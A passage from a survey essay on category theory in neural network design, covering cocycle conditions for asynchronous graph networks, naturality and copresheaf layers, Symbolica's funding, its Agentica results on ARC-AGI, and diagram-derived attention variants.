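where v runs over the neighbours with an edge into u. The message function ψ produces one message per neighbour, the aggregator ⊕ combines the messages (by adding them or taking the maximum, for example), and the update function φ computes the new state.

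Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train such networks to carry out textbook algorithms. They expect a network to need fewer examples when its structure resembles the algorithm's, a property they call algorithmic alignment. Ordinary message passing suits many algorithms poorly because every node sends messages at every layer. In depth-first search, which explores a graph along one path at a time, at most one node receives a meaningful update per step. On a graph of 64 nodes, the network recomputes all 64 states and must learn to leave at least 63 unchanged, which is surprisingly hard.

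One remedy is to let each node update at its own time, but this gives up the speed of processing all nodes in parallel. Dudzik and colleagues kept the parallel network and asked which conditions on φ, ψ and ⊕ guarantee the same output as an asynchronous schedule.

### The conditions on nodes and edges

The messages a node can receive form a monoid M, whose identity 1 is the empty message and whose product n·m means "m, then n". When message m arrives at a node in state s, the node moves to a new state, m•s, and emits an argument, δₘ(s), which is an input to the message functions on its outgoing edges. Arguments also form a monoid, with operation + and the empty argument 0 as its identity.

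If two messages arrive, the node can merge them first or process them one at a time. The final state is the same in both cases if the messages obey the two laws of a group action, 1•s = s and (n·m)•s = n•(m•s), though they need no inverses. The emitted arguments also have to agree, which gives

δ₁(s) = 0 and δₙ.ₘ(s) = δₙ(m•s) + δₘ(s),

where the subscript n.m stands for the product n·m. Mathematicians call a function with these two properties a 1-cocycle. Dudzik and colleagues conclude that a node's output is independent of how its messages are grouped if and only if its rule for generating arguments is a 1-cocycle. The condition therefore concerns what a node sends on, while the action laws concern how it updates itself.

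Carrying in ordinary addition is a familiar 1-cocycle. Let the state be the digit 7 and the messages be "add 5" and then "add 8". Adding 5 gives the digit 2 and carries 1, and adding 8 gives the digit 0 and carries another 1. Adding 13 at once gives 20, so the digit is again 0 and the carry is 2.

An edge has no state of its own. Its message function turns arguments into messages, and it can run before all its arguments have arrived only if

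ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(a + b) = ψ(a)·ψ(b).

This makes ψ a monoid homomorphism. If ψ takes several inputs, such as the states of both sender and receiver, the same equations must hold for each input with the others fixed.

### A Bellman–Ford update

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. Each node keeps the shortest distance found so far and passes improvements on to its neighbours. Messages, states and arguments are all distances, the monoid operation is the minimum, and the empty message is ∞. When a message lowers a node's distance, the node emits the new distance. Otherwise it emits ∞. Dudzik and colleagues negate the lengths and use the maximum, which is equivalent.

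Suppose a node's best distance is 9, and two neighbours offer routes of length 7 and 5.

- If the node merges the messages first, it receives min(7, 5) = 5, changes its state to 5 and emits 5.
- If it processes 7 first, it changes to 7 and emits 7, then changes to 5 and emits 5. The combined argument is min(7, 5) = 5.
- If it processes 5 first, it changes to 5 and emits 5. The message 7 is no improvement, so it emits ∞, and the combined argument is again 5.

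Now let an outgoing edge have length 4, so that ψ(a) = a + 4. Merging before the edge gives 5 + 4 = 9, and merging after it gives min(11, 9) = 9. The empty argument stays empty because ∞ + 4 = ∞. Bellman–Ford therefore satisfies all the conditions.

If a network adds up its messages and each node sends its whole new state, as in ordinary message passing, the result depends on whether nodes merge their messages or process them separately. Suppose a node has state 1 and receives the messages 2 and 3. If the node merges them, its state becomes 6 and it sends 6. If it processes them separately, it sends 3 and then 6, which add up to 9. Taking the maximum avoids this double counting because it is idempotent, meaning that max(a, a) = a. Addition would also work if the node sent only the increase in its state, because it would send either 5 at once or 2 and then 3. Dudzik and colleagues left the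 design of such argument functions to later work.

### From the conditions to a trained layer

The simplest network that meets the conditions on nodes uses the maximum as both aggregator and update function. This network is almost identical to PathGNN, which Hao Tang and colleagues published in 2020 with the Bellman–Ford algorithm in mind. So far, the theory has explained why an existing design suits its task.

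The condition on edges led to a new message function, the tropical linear map, which preserves maxima. An ordinary linear message function may not preserve them. For example, if ψ(x) = −x, then ψ(max(2, 5)) = −5, but max(ψ(2), ψ(5)) = −2. A tropical linear map is a matrix multiplication with addition replaced by the maximum and multiplication replaced by addition, so output i is the largest of the values Aᵢⱼ + xⱼ. With a single feature, it adds a fixed number to the input, as a road adds its length to a route.

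Tropical maps are hard to train because corrections reach only the entry that attains the maximum. Dudzik and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum inside the map with the smooth function log(eˣ + eʸ) and called the result a log-semiring layer. This layer satisfies the homomorphism condition only approximately. For instance, with all matrix entries zero, the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) each give about 3.05, but their entrywise maximum, (3, 3), gives about 3.69. On some tasks, they also put an ordinary linear layer in front, which moves the network further from the condition.

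They compared three networks on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms that trains networks on small inputs and tests them on larger ones. They trained each network separately on each algorithm and averaged the results over six random seeds. To isolate the effect of the conditions, they restricted the baselines to linear message and update functions and left out a stronger form of message passing over triples of nodes.

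| Network | Aggregator | Update | Message function | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | Linear layer with ReLU | Linear | 3 |
| Max | Maximum | Maximum | Linear | 2 |
| Log-semiring | Maximum | Maximum | Log-semiring | 1 |

The researchers published the scores as a bar chart without numerical values. On algorithms where many nodes can usefully update at once, such as breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, both networks based on the maximum generalised much better than the sum network. On sequential algorithms, such as depth-first search and topological sorting, the log-semiring network often did better than the max network or varied less between seeds.

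The comparison between sum and maximum is weak evidence for the cocycle condition. Researchers already knew that the maximum helps on algorithmic tasks, and a fairer baseline would have combined the maximum with a learned update function. The comparison between the max and log-semiring networks is cleaner, but some of the improvement may come from the log-semiring function being nonlinear in ordinary arithmetic, since the function it replaced is linear.

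Even so, this is a new layer that its designers derived, built and tested, so it counts as a modest new architecture. Most of the mathematics behind it is the algebra of monoids. Dudzik and colleagues mention in an appendix that a monoid is a category with one object, but they do not pursue the point.

### What became of the approach

The networks that now lead CLRS-30 were designed differently. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) stores a state for every ordered pair of nodes and updates the pair (i, k) by combining (i, j) with (j, k) for every intermediate node j. Like arrows in a category, two pairs combine when the first ends where the second begins, but Yu and colleagues took this rule from the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm. Their average score is 96.64%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached 97.04% with a related design trained only on final answers, and 97.98%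 by choosing between two versions of it for each task, in some cases after seeing results. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that networks with discrete states, trained on the algorithm's intermediate steps, had already solved several of the thirty problems with perfect accuracy.

The use of maxima has lasted better than the use of cocycles. *Tropical Attention* (2025) built an attention layer on tropical arithmetic, and it beat standard attention on most of the combinatorial problems tested when inputs differed from the training data. All those problems were synthetic. Mohsenvand also found that smooth approximations of the kind Dudzik and colleagues had used can reduce accuracy. A network trained with a soft count to pick the largest item from a set fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items, but with the same weights and a hard count it was at least 99.96% accurate.

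Dudzik and colleagues never ran their networks asynchronously. In *Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild*, Solodova, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that common graph networks make catastrophically wrong predictions when nodes update at different times. This would rule them out for robot swarms or sensor networks, where there may be no shared clock. Solodova and colleagues' alternative to cocycles was a class of networks whose states are defined implicitly, as the solution of an equation or optimisation problem. They proved these networks robust using convergence results from distributed optimisation, the earliest of which dates from 1982.

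### Naturality in place of equivariance

Other researchers have derived layers from the naturality equation, which generalises equivariance to categories with many objects. *Natural Graph Networks* (de Haan, Cohen and Welling, 2020) uses it to address a known weakness of message passing. An ordinary message-passing network treats all neighbours alike, so it cannot distinguish certain graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours.

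Their category has graphs as objects and node relabellings as arrows. A layer K has a map K_G for each graph G. For every relabelling from G to G′, applying K_G and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling and then applying K_G′. Two graphs that are not relabellings of each other can have unrelated maps, whereas the usual equivariant approach uses one map for all graphs with n nodes.

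To make this practical on large graphs, de Haan and colleagues imposed the same condition on the small neighbourhood of each edge. Edges with matching neighbourhoods must share weights. If a neighbourhood has a symmetry, such as a swap of two nodes, the weights must also commute with it, as the matrix [[a, b], [b, a]] does in the two-pixel example. A single group cannot express this rule because different edges have different symmetries, so the categorical formulation did affect the design here.

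In its pure form, though, the rule is impractical. In a social network, few edges have matching neighbourhoods, so almost no weights are shared and the layer cannot generalise. The researchers instead computed each message with a second, small graph network that runs on the edge's neighbourhood, and proved that this construction satisfies naturality automatically.

"Natural Graph Networks" tested the pure form on handwritten digits projected onto an icosahedron, where it reached 98.82% accuracy, against 96.17% for an ordinary graph network with six times as many channels. On this regular grid the natural network is nearly the same as the gauge-equivariant networks that Cohen and others introduced in 2019, so the test is weak evidence of what naturality adds. The practical form was tested on seven standard graph classification datasets, the largest with 4,127 graphs. Compared with published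 results for other methods, it came first on one dataset, second on four, fifth on one and eleventh on one. It also distinguished all the graphs in a set of 15 highly regular ones, on which both an ordinary network and a more computationally demanding global one failed completely. Each training run used one GPU.

Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, extends the theory from relabellings, which can always be undone, to arrows that can't be undone, such as the steps of a hierarchy. He proves that networks built from his layers can approximate every continuous map that satisfies naturality, but the theorem doesn't show that they learn well.

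Maruyama (2025), in *Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition*, tests the approach on recognising six activities, such as walking and sitting, from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope. His category combines two groups, time shifts and changes in sensor gain, with a hierarchy that leads from single axes to sensors to the full signal. Naturality along the hierarchy requires a signal from the accelerometer alone to produce features for the accelerometer alone, and likewise for the gyroscope, so the linear layers may not mix the two sensors.

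At test time, Maruyama shifted the recordings, changed the gains and rotated the phone at random. His network, CatEquiv, had a macro-F1 score (an average over activities that combines precision and recall) of 0.73. An ordinary convolutional network whose time axis wraps around scored 0.42, and one without wrap-around scored 0.12. He trained the baselines on matching augmented data, as a fair test requires. But the weaker baseline's accuracy was 17.5%, hardly better than guessing among six activities, so it may not have been trained well.

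The ablations, which removed one component at a time, also suggest that most of the gain came from outside the category. The two largest drops, 0.22 and 0.18, came from removing parts that handle rotation, which his category does not include. He treats rotations separately, when the network reads out its features. Removing the wrapping of the time axis, an ordinary group symmetry, caused a drop of 0.10. He reported no ablation of the ban on mixing sensors, the only constraint that goes beyond groups, and no comparison with a group-equivariant network. Ignoring rotation also hurt performance, because it hides the direction of gravity. In one representative run, CatEquiv scored 0.97 on walking but only 0.36 on sitting.

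### Copresheaves and learned transport

*Copresheaf Topological Neural Networks* (Hajij, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) uses category theory to add freedom rather than remove it. A copresheaf on a directed graph assigns a vector space to each node and a linear map to each edge. The map translates the sending node's features into the receiving node's space. A copresheaf is thus a functor from the paths of the graph to vector spaces. Any choice of linear maps on the edges gives such a functor, so the weights don't have to satisfy any equation and none are eliminated.

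This generality lets Hajij and colleagues redescribe convolutional networks, transformers and many graph networks as special cases. Their one design proposal is to let the maps between two nodes differ by direction. In earlier sheaf neural networks, two nodes exchange information through a space attached to the edge between them, which forces the map in one direction to be the transpose of the map in the other. A copresheaf has no edge space, so it avoids this constraint. In the classification experiments, each map is the identity plus a correction that the network computes from the features of both nodes. The physics experiments use learned maps built from outer products, in which each entry of one vector multiplies each entry of another.

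| Test | Ordinary network | Copresheaf version | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equation, squared error | 0.000264 | 0.000090 | 100 |
| Advection, squared error | 0.000352 | 0.000120 | 100 |
| Stokes flow, squared error | 0.0175 | 0.0148 | 40 |
| Molecules (GCN), accuracy | 67.4% | 72.1% | about 38 |
| Molecules (GraphSAGE), accuracy | 68.9% | 73.2% | about 38 |
| Molecules (GIN), accuracy | 70.0% | 72.4% | about 38 |
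| Synthetic complexes, accuracy | 94.0% | 97.0% | 50 |

The copresheaf version did better in every comparison, and the reductions in error on the heat and advection equations are large. The classification results are less convincing. Each molecule accounts for 2.6 percentage points, so the gains amount to one or two molecules per run. The baselines were also weak. GIN, a standard graph network, scores 89.4% on the same molecules in the table that de Haan and colleagues compiled, although under a more favourable testing procedure. The copresheaf versions also have extra learned weights, which could account for some of the improvement. Hajij and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and describe their tests as "modest-scale".

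*On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that ordinary tensor operations can express any copresheaf network, and calls the copresheaf framework "effectively a categorical language" for a particular type of these operations. *Topological Neural Operators* (2026) introduces an architecture with an option to replace fixed rules for moving features between neighbouring cells with learned copresheaf maps. Setting the maps to the identity recovers the fixed rules, so an engineer can measure directly whether learning the maps helps.

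## Symbolica: a company founded on symbolic reasoning that turned to category theory

Researchers used small experiments to test all the layers described so far. Symbolica, where Gavranović and Lessard worked when they wrote the position paper, raised $33 million to build models from category theory on a larger scale.

### From hypergraphs to categories

George Morgan founded Symbolica in 2022 after four years at Tesla, where he was a senior engineer on Autopilot. According to Goldman (2024), in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, Morgan had argued with Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, about the company's reliance on ever larger models and more data. Morgan wanted models that process information according to rules, an approach he called structured reasoning. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave him $2 million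 to test the idea.

Goldman wrote that the $2 million was for showing that category theory could give models the ability to reason. Two days later, Gavranović and Lessard corrected this in the comments under Baez's post about jobs at the company. They wrote that the money was for symbolic reasoning in general and that the original plan was hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of points, and rewriting replaces one pattern in it with another according to fixed rules. For instance, a program could store x·(y + z) as a hypergraph and apply a rule that turns it into x·y + x·z. Symbolica hoped to use rewriting to make learning more efficient, but the approach proved unviable. By their account, the company turned to categorical deep learning about five months before the comment, or around November 2023.

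In April 2024, Symbolica announced a second round of $31 million, led by Khosla's firm (Tong, *Symbolica raises $31 million to develop AI systems to compete with OpenAI*, Reuters). Goldman gives $33 million for this round, but VentureBeat reported that figure as the total including the seed money. Gavranović and Lessard credited the round to their own research programme, including the position paper, and to a text model that was not autoregressive. This means that the model did not generate text one piece at a time by predicting each piece from those before it. They said the engineers' work on this model was independent of the categorical research and that the company now planned to merge the two.

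Khosla told Goldman that he did not understand the paper but was impressed by the people the idea attracted. The investment is therefore poor evidence that a categorical architecture already worked.

Gavranović told fellow category theorists that the money would pay for the research programme, staff and computing power. The company advertised posts in the UK and Australia and hired established category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani. Baez (2025) wrote in *Category Theorists in AI* that Morgan "was never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. According to Baez, after continued disagreements Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing what happened.

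Baez is friends with many of the category theorists he writes about, and his post does not include Morgan's side. If his account is right, the dispute reached a crisis less than a year after the funding announcement. That is little time for a research programme of this kind, and a founder who prefers another method may end a programme even if it is going well. Like the funding, the split is therefore weak evidence about the theory's merits.

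### What the company promised

Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" and that he was "exceedingly confident" it would work. He told VentureBeat that the company's main aim was a general method for generating architectures, although it would also sell a model. This aim is close to that of the position paper, but Symbolica also has a commercial deadline.

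On its website at the time, the company promised models with a structured picture of the world that would be "explainable and verifiable" (quoted in *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*). It named writing code and proving theorems as its first markets. Semafor's *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI* (2024) also described the product under development as a coding tool.

Code and proofs are sensible targets for an algebraic approach because both have an exact grammar and a computer can check the result. One participant in the LessWrong discussion agreed that tools for code and proofs would have commercial value, but noted that structured methods have a poor record on tasks with messy boundaries, such as classification.

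A proof checker can verify a proof whatever system wrote it, so a categorical architecture adds verifiability only if it guarantees the behaviour of the model itself. Language models have improved greatly at the tasks Symbolica chose. Morgan said in 2024 that transformers were not very good at coding or reasoning. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory, as OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

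### How Agentica works

Symbolica's main public release is Agentica, an open-source framework for building agents, which are programs that let a language model take a series of actions towards a goal. Agentica does not include its own model, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

The language model works in a persistent Python session. It writes code, the session runs it, and the model reads the result before writing more. Variables stay in memory between steps, so the model does not have to copy large objects into its text to reuse them. The model can also call other agents, give each one a task and selected objects, and specify the type of answer it must return.

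Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) applies this to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Suppose the rule is to mirror the grid from left to right and the model first guesses a half-turn. It writes the half-turn as a Python function and runs it on the examples. This exposes the error unless every example is symmetrical from top to bottom, in which case a half-turn and a mirror image give the same grid. Once the model sees the error, it can revise the function or ask another agent to test a different rule. It finishes by returning the code and an explanation.

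Symbolica compared three language models with and without Agentica on the 120 public evaluation puzzles:

| Language model | Score alone | Cost per puzzle | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | $3.81 | 85.28% | $6.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% (107 puzzles) | $2.05 | 70.27% | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | $1.37 | 49.58% | $10.40 |

On all 120 puzzles, GPT-5.2 alone scored 53.33%, so the improvement for that model is larger than the table shows. But the comparison does not control for cost. With Opus 4.5, Agentica cost more than seven times as much per puzzle as the model alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

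Another result suggests that calling further agents contributed little. Chakravorty and colleagues had built a similar Python session for GPT-5.2 that couldn't call further agents, and it scored 68.33%, about two puzzles out of 120 below Symbolica's 70.27%. Symbolica acknowledges that the two scores are comparable.

The link to category theory is also loose. Agentica is useful engineering, but it is not an architecture derived from categorical principles. On its home page, Symbolica describes types and composition as "two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory" and presents Agentica as an application of them, but ordinary typed programming languages have both. Symbolica also credits work on recursive language models by Alex Zhang and colleagues for the idea of agents that call agents.

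### The ARC-AGI-3 result and the dispute over it

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder successor to these puzzles, made up of turn-based games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends on how many actions it needs at each level compared with first-time human players.

On the day the benchmark launched in March 2026, Symbolica published an unverified score of 36.08% on the 25 public games in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its agent, which used Opus 4.6, completed 113 of 182 levels and finished seven games for a total of $1,005. Opus 4.6 without Agentica had scored 0.25% and cost $8,900.

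People then argued about the harness, which is the software and prompts that connect a model to a test. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, a user named lairv relayed the company's position that its harness was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that "it is 100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former Agentica developer answered that the framework is general, but each application needs its own tools and instructions for using them.

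The developer's distinction is fair, but Chollet's objection still applies to the score. The games test how a system copes with something unfamiliar, and instructions written for those games remove part of the difficulty. Another participant pointed out that the public games are for development and quoted the benchmark paper's statement that they are "materially easier" than the private ones. One critic asked how Opus would do with the same harness, but Symbolica's agent was already running Opus. A more useful comparison would have given Opus a different harness with a similar memory, and later results come close to that.

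Official ARC-AGI-3 scores, which are measured on private games, were very low at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best verified score in July at 7.78%. Their own harness has a language model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games, but that score is also unverified.

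OpenAI tripled its scores with a much simpler setup, which let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. With these two settings, Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Agentica had scored 70.15% on the same game in March. Much of Agentica's advantage over the bare model may therefore have come from giving the model a working memory, although no published experiment separates this from the effect of the specialised prompts.

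Symbolica's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were impressive when it published them, but language models can now score higher on both benchmarks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the second harness, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries must be open source and run offline, scored 72.56%. In the competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best entry scored 91.25% on a private set.

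### The unpublished architecture

Symbolica has not publicly abandoned its original goal. On its research page, the company says it is designing a general-purpose engine for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" (an LLM is a large language model). It describes a system that would run recursive programs inside the model and guarantee that the programs it generates are correct. The system would use a single representation to propose a plan, test it and learn from the result.

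These are specific design goals, and the first addresses the weakness at recursion that Gavranović had attributed to transformers. But Symbolica does not explain on the page how the architecture achieves any of them. It names no finished model, reports no measurements and directs readers to Agentica for the first steps. It also says that general program synthesis is "not yet solved" and that success is not guaranteed. On its home page, Symbolica is less cautious and claims in the present tense that its models provide "provable invariants of model behavior under all conditions".

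A claim like that should come with a theorem stating which properties hold for which models. As of early December 2026, Symbolica appears to have published neither such a theorem nor a test of a model built on the architecture. The text model that helped attract investors in 2024 also seems to have remained private. Until Symbolica releases a model or a technical description, outsiders cannot tell whether the architecture is new or whether it works.

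### What the research leads did next

Lessard's recent work is harder to trace than Gavranović's. Both appear in *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (December 2025), a podcast episode that also features Dudzik and Veličković, two of their co-authors on the position paper. The episode presents category theory as a remedy for language models' unreliable arithmetic, which suggests that the group's view of the problem had changed little since 2024.

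Gavranović is now working on related problems at GLAIVE, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a non-profit company that also employs Ghani. The British research agency ARIA supports GLAIVE through a £59 million programme on mathematical safeguards for AI. In an April 2026 post, Gavranović, writing as bgavran (2026), asked how to train a network to generate a dependent pair that is correct by construction. In a dependent pair, the first item determines the type of the second, as when a number n is followed by a list of exactly n entries. A correct-by-construction network could not produce the number 3 with a list of four entries, which can happen when a network generates the number and the list separately.

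In *TensorType*, Gavranović (2026) also presents a software library for tensors, the arrays of numbers on which neural networks operate. It is written in Idris 2, a programming language whose types can express conditions such as the length of a list. The library describes each kind of data by its possible shapes and the positions in each shape that hold a value. It builds a tensor by folding over a list of these descriptions, nesting one inside another. Fixed-length rows produce the usual rectangular arrays, but the library can also build branching tensors from binary trees.

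An index into a tree is a path through it. If the left branch of a tree is a single leaf, the path "left, then left again" does not exist, and the compiler rejects it before the program runs. Python packages such as PyTorch normally report an invalid index only when the program reaches it, so TensorType catches some errors earlier. It can also rearrange a tensor's shape in constant time, which NumPy and PyTorch already do by other means. Gavranović argues that researchers lose useful information when they flatten proofs and algebraic expressions into sequences for a network. TensorType makes this claim easier to test, but he does not report a network trained on trees that outperforms one trained on sequences.

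## Fourteen attention mechanisms generated from diagrams

Symbolica's architecture remains private, but a group at Quantinuum has published a smaller attempt to derive new designs from category theory. Quantinuum is a quantum computing company that also uses string diagrams to define interpretability. In *On the Anatomy of Attention* (2024), Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues drew existing forms of attention in a single diagram language, recombined their parts mechanically and trained the resulting models.

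The position paper treated attention as one permutation-equivariant function among many, while Khatri and colleagues look at its parts. For each position in a text, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It scores position i against position j by comparing the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The standard transformer takes the dot product of query and key, divides it by the square root of their dimension, and applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

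### Parallel boxes and holes

In this language, wires carry arrays of numbers and boxes are continuous functions. A dashed frame around a box means the network applies it to every item in parallel, as when a transformer puts all 4,096 positions of a text through the same small network. Two nested frames apply a function to every entry of a matrix. If each copy also passes a value to the next, the same notation describes a recurrent network. Marks on the wires show each array's size and distinguish sizes that the designer fixes from the length of the text, which varies with the input.

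Filled boxes have learnable parameters. Khatri and colleagues treat each one as a universal approximator, a component that can compute any function with the given inputs and outputs if its parameters are right. A rewrite may therefore replace a filled box with any diagram of the same type, including one that contains more filled boxes. For example, replacing a learned function with x + f(x) adds a residual connection, which carries the input around a layer. The new network is a special case of the old one. Vincent Abbott's neural circuit diagrams are a similar notation, which Abbott later extended to GPU algorithms. Crescenzi points out that they allow only rewrites between equal functions, so they cannot express that one network is a special case of another.

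Khatri and colleagues prove that rewriting and parallel repetition give the same result in either order. Their formal construction does not yet cover learned boxes that share parameters (weight tying), which the position paper set out to explain. Universal approximation is also an idealisation, because real layers have a fixed size and the learned maps that produce queries and keys in a standard transformer are only linear.

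As a first demonstration, Khatri and colleagues retrace the steps that led to the 2017 transformer from the recurrent translation network in which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention. They replace the recurrent cells with functions that ignore their recurrent input, which lets all positions run in parallel, and fill the hole for the scoring function with a scaled dot product. One step, feeding in the input text as the queries, is not a rewrite. The rewrites show that the other steps are allowed, but they are no reason to choose a dot product over another function, since a hole accepts any function of the right type. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the historical steps came from human inspiration.

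### From softmax attention to linear attention

Their second derivation is more exact. It starts from attention with an unspecified similarity function, sim, whose output at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ).

Softmax attention uses sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. The next step replaces this with sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function that turns a vector into a list of non-negative features. This changes what the network computes, because no finite list of features reproduces the exponential exactly. The later steps leave the network's output unchanged.

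Let n be the number of positions. Let Q′ and K′ be the matrices whose rows are φ(qᵢ) and φ(kⱼ), let V hold the values, and let 1 be a column of ones. The similarities form the n × n matrix Q′K′ᵀ. The diagram divides each row of this matrix by its sum and multiplies the result by V. Three uses of the associativity of matrix multiplication then give linear attention:

1. Divide after multiplying by V instead of before. The numerators are then (Q′K′ᵀ)V and the row sums are (Q′K′ᵀ)1.
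2. Regroup the numerators as Q′(K′ᵀV).
3. Regroup the row sums as Q′(K′ᵀ1).

The network no longer has to compute the n × n matrix. Suppose a text has two positions, whose keys have the features (1, 0) and (1, 1) and whose values are 10 and 20. A query with features (1, 2) has similarities 1 and 3, so the output is (1·10 + 3·20)/4 = 17.5. The regrouped version first multiplies each key's features by its value and adds the results, which gives (30, 20). It also adds the features alone, which gives (2, 1). The query then produces the same output, (1·30 + 2·20)/(1·2 + 2·1) = 70/4 = 17.5. A second query with features (2, 0) can reuse both sums, and its output is 60/4 = 15.

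For 4,096 positions and vectors of length 64, each of the two main products in the original order takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 64 multiplications, or about 1.07 billion. After regrouping, each takes 4,096 × 64 × 64, or about 16.8 million, which is 64 times fewer. Memory use also falls, because a 64 × 64 matrix with 4,096 entries replaces a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million. In general, regrouping reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of n/d, where n is the number of positions and d is the vector length, so it saves more on longer texts but takes more multiplications than the original order when n is smaller than d.

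Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues had already published linear attention in 2020, and the algebra is ordinary matrix multiplication, so the derivation redescribes a known method. The diagrams do make it easy to see how the computation scales with text length. Any wire with two marks for text length carries a number of values that grows with the square of the length, and no such wire remains after the regrouping.

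Khatri and colleagues also arrange published variants in a family tree. The root is a "primordial attention" with holes for the parts that vary. Linear transformers fill in the similarity function differently, sparse attention restricts which positions can exchange information, and Gaussian attention multiplies the weights by a bell-shaped window. Khatri and colleagues chose a root general enough to include the variants they wanted to classify, so the tree is a convenient catalogue. Crescenzi compares it to the position paper's classification of recurrent cells, but in that classification the shape of the data determined how a cell repeats.

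### Generating and training the variants

For the experiment, Khatri and colleagues chose five kinds of component. Two come from softmax attention, one to prepare the weights and one to apply them to the values. The next two are their counterparts from linear attention, where φ(x) is x + 1 for positive x and eˣ otherwise. The fifth is a learned function that merges two streams of data.

The 14 mechanisms come from enumerating every diagram of at most five components that takes in one sequence and returns one, with any number of copies of the input allowed. Diagrams that only place simpler mechanisms one after another were removed, since stacking layers already does this. Where the paper's rewrites showed two diagrams to be equivalent, the one with fewer components was kept. M0 is the linear attention of 2020, and M1 is standard softmax attention.

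The researchers built each mechanism into a decoder-only transformer, which predicts the next word from the previous ones. The models had one to five layers, four attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) per layer and an embedding dimension of 512. Every learned box, including those that produce queries and keys, was a network with one hidden layer, so even M1 differed slightly from a normal transformer. Variants with linear components were unstable in training until the researchers added extra normalisation.

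They trained the models from scratch on Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus published in 1993, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. They tuned the initial learning rate separately for each model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

All 14 mechanisms performed comparably. The gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the variation from tuning a single model's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The researchers found no obvious connection between a mechanism's structure and its score. M11 with four layers had the best result, a perplexity of 76.16, and M1 was the next best mechanism.

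The linear variants were no faster, which Khatri and colleagues attribute to the short context. The models saw only 35 words at a time, the length that worked best in the tests, and each head used vectors of length 128. At these sizes, by the count given earlier, regrouping the products takes about 3.7 times as many multiplications as the original order.

The experiment produced new designs, and the researchers built them and compared them with standard attention under the same training procedure, which is more than the position paper offers. But engineers have no reason to switch to a mechanism that only matches the standard one.

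### Does the form of attention matter?

Khatri and colleagues suggest two readings of the result. One is that the form of attention matters little, and any sufficiently expressive way of exchanging data between positions would do. They cite FNet and MLP-Mixer, which perform well but mix positions quite differently. This reading would cast doubt on popular explanations of transformers based on the roles of queries, keys and values, such as the tutorials by Jay Alammar and Grant Sanderson. Such explanations might be intuitive, and even locally correct, without explaining why transformers work in general.

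The other possibility is that form does matter and M11's small lead is real. If so, very large attention mechanisms might perform better still, and an automated search through combinations of components might find them faster than people refining one part at a time. But M11's lead over M1 is also smaller than the variation from tuning, so it could easily be luck.

The small scale weakens the first reading too. An LSTM, a recurrent network without attention, had reached a perplexity of 78.4 on the same corpus in 2014, about as good as the best variant's, so the test is unlikely to reveal differences between forms of attention. A later LSTM reached 44.9, and GPT-3 reached 20.5 without training on the corpus specifically. A context of 35 words also gives attention little distant information to retrieve. All 14 mechanisms contain components of softmax or linear attention, both of which compare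 queries with keys by dot products, so the experiment can't show that a network could do without this comparison.

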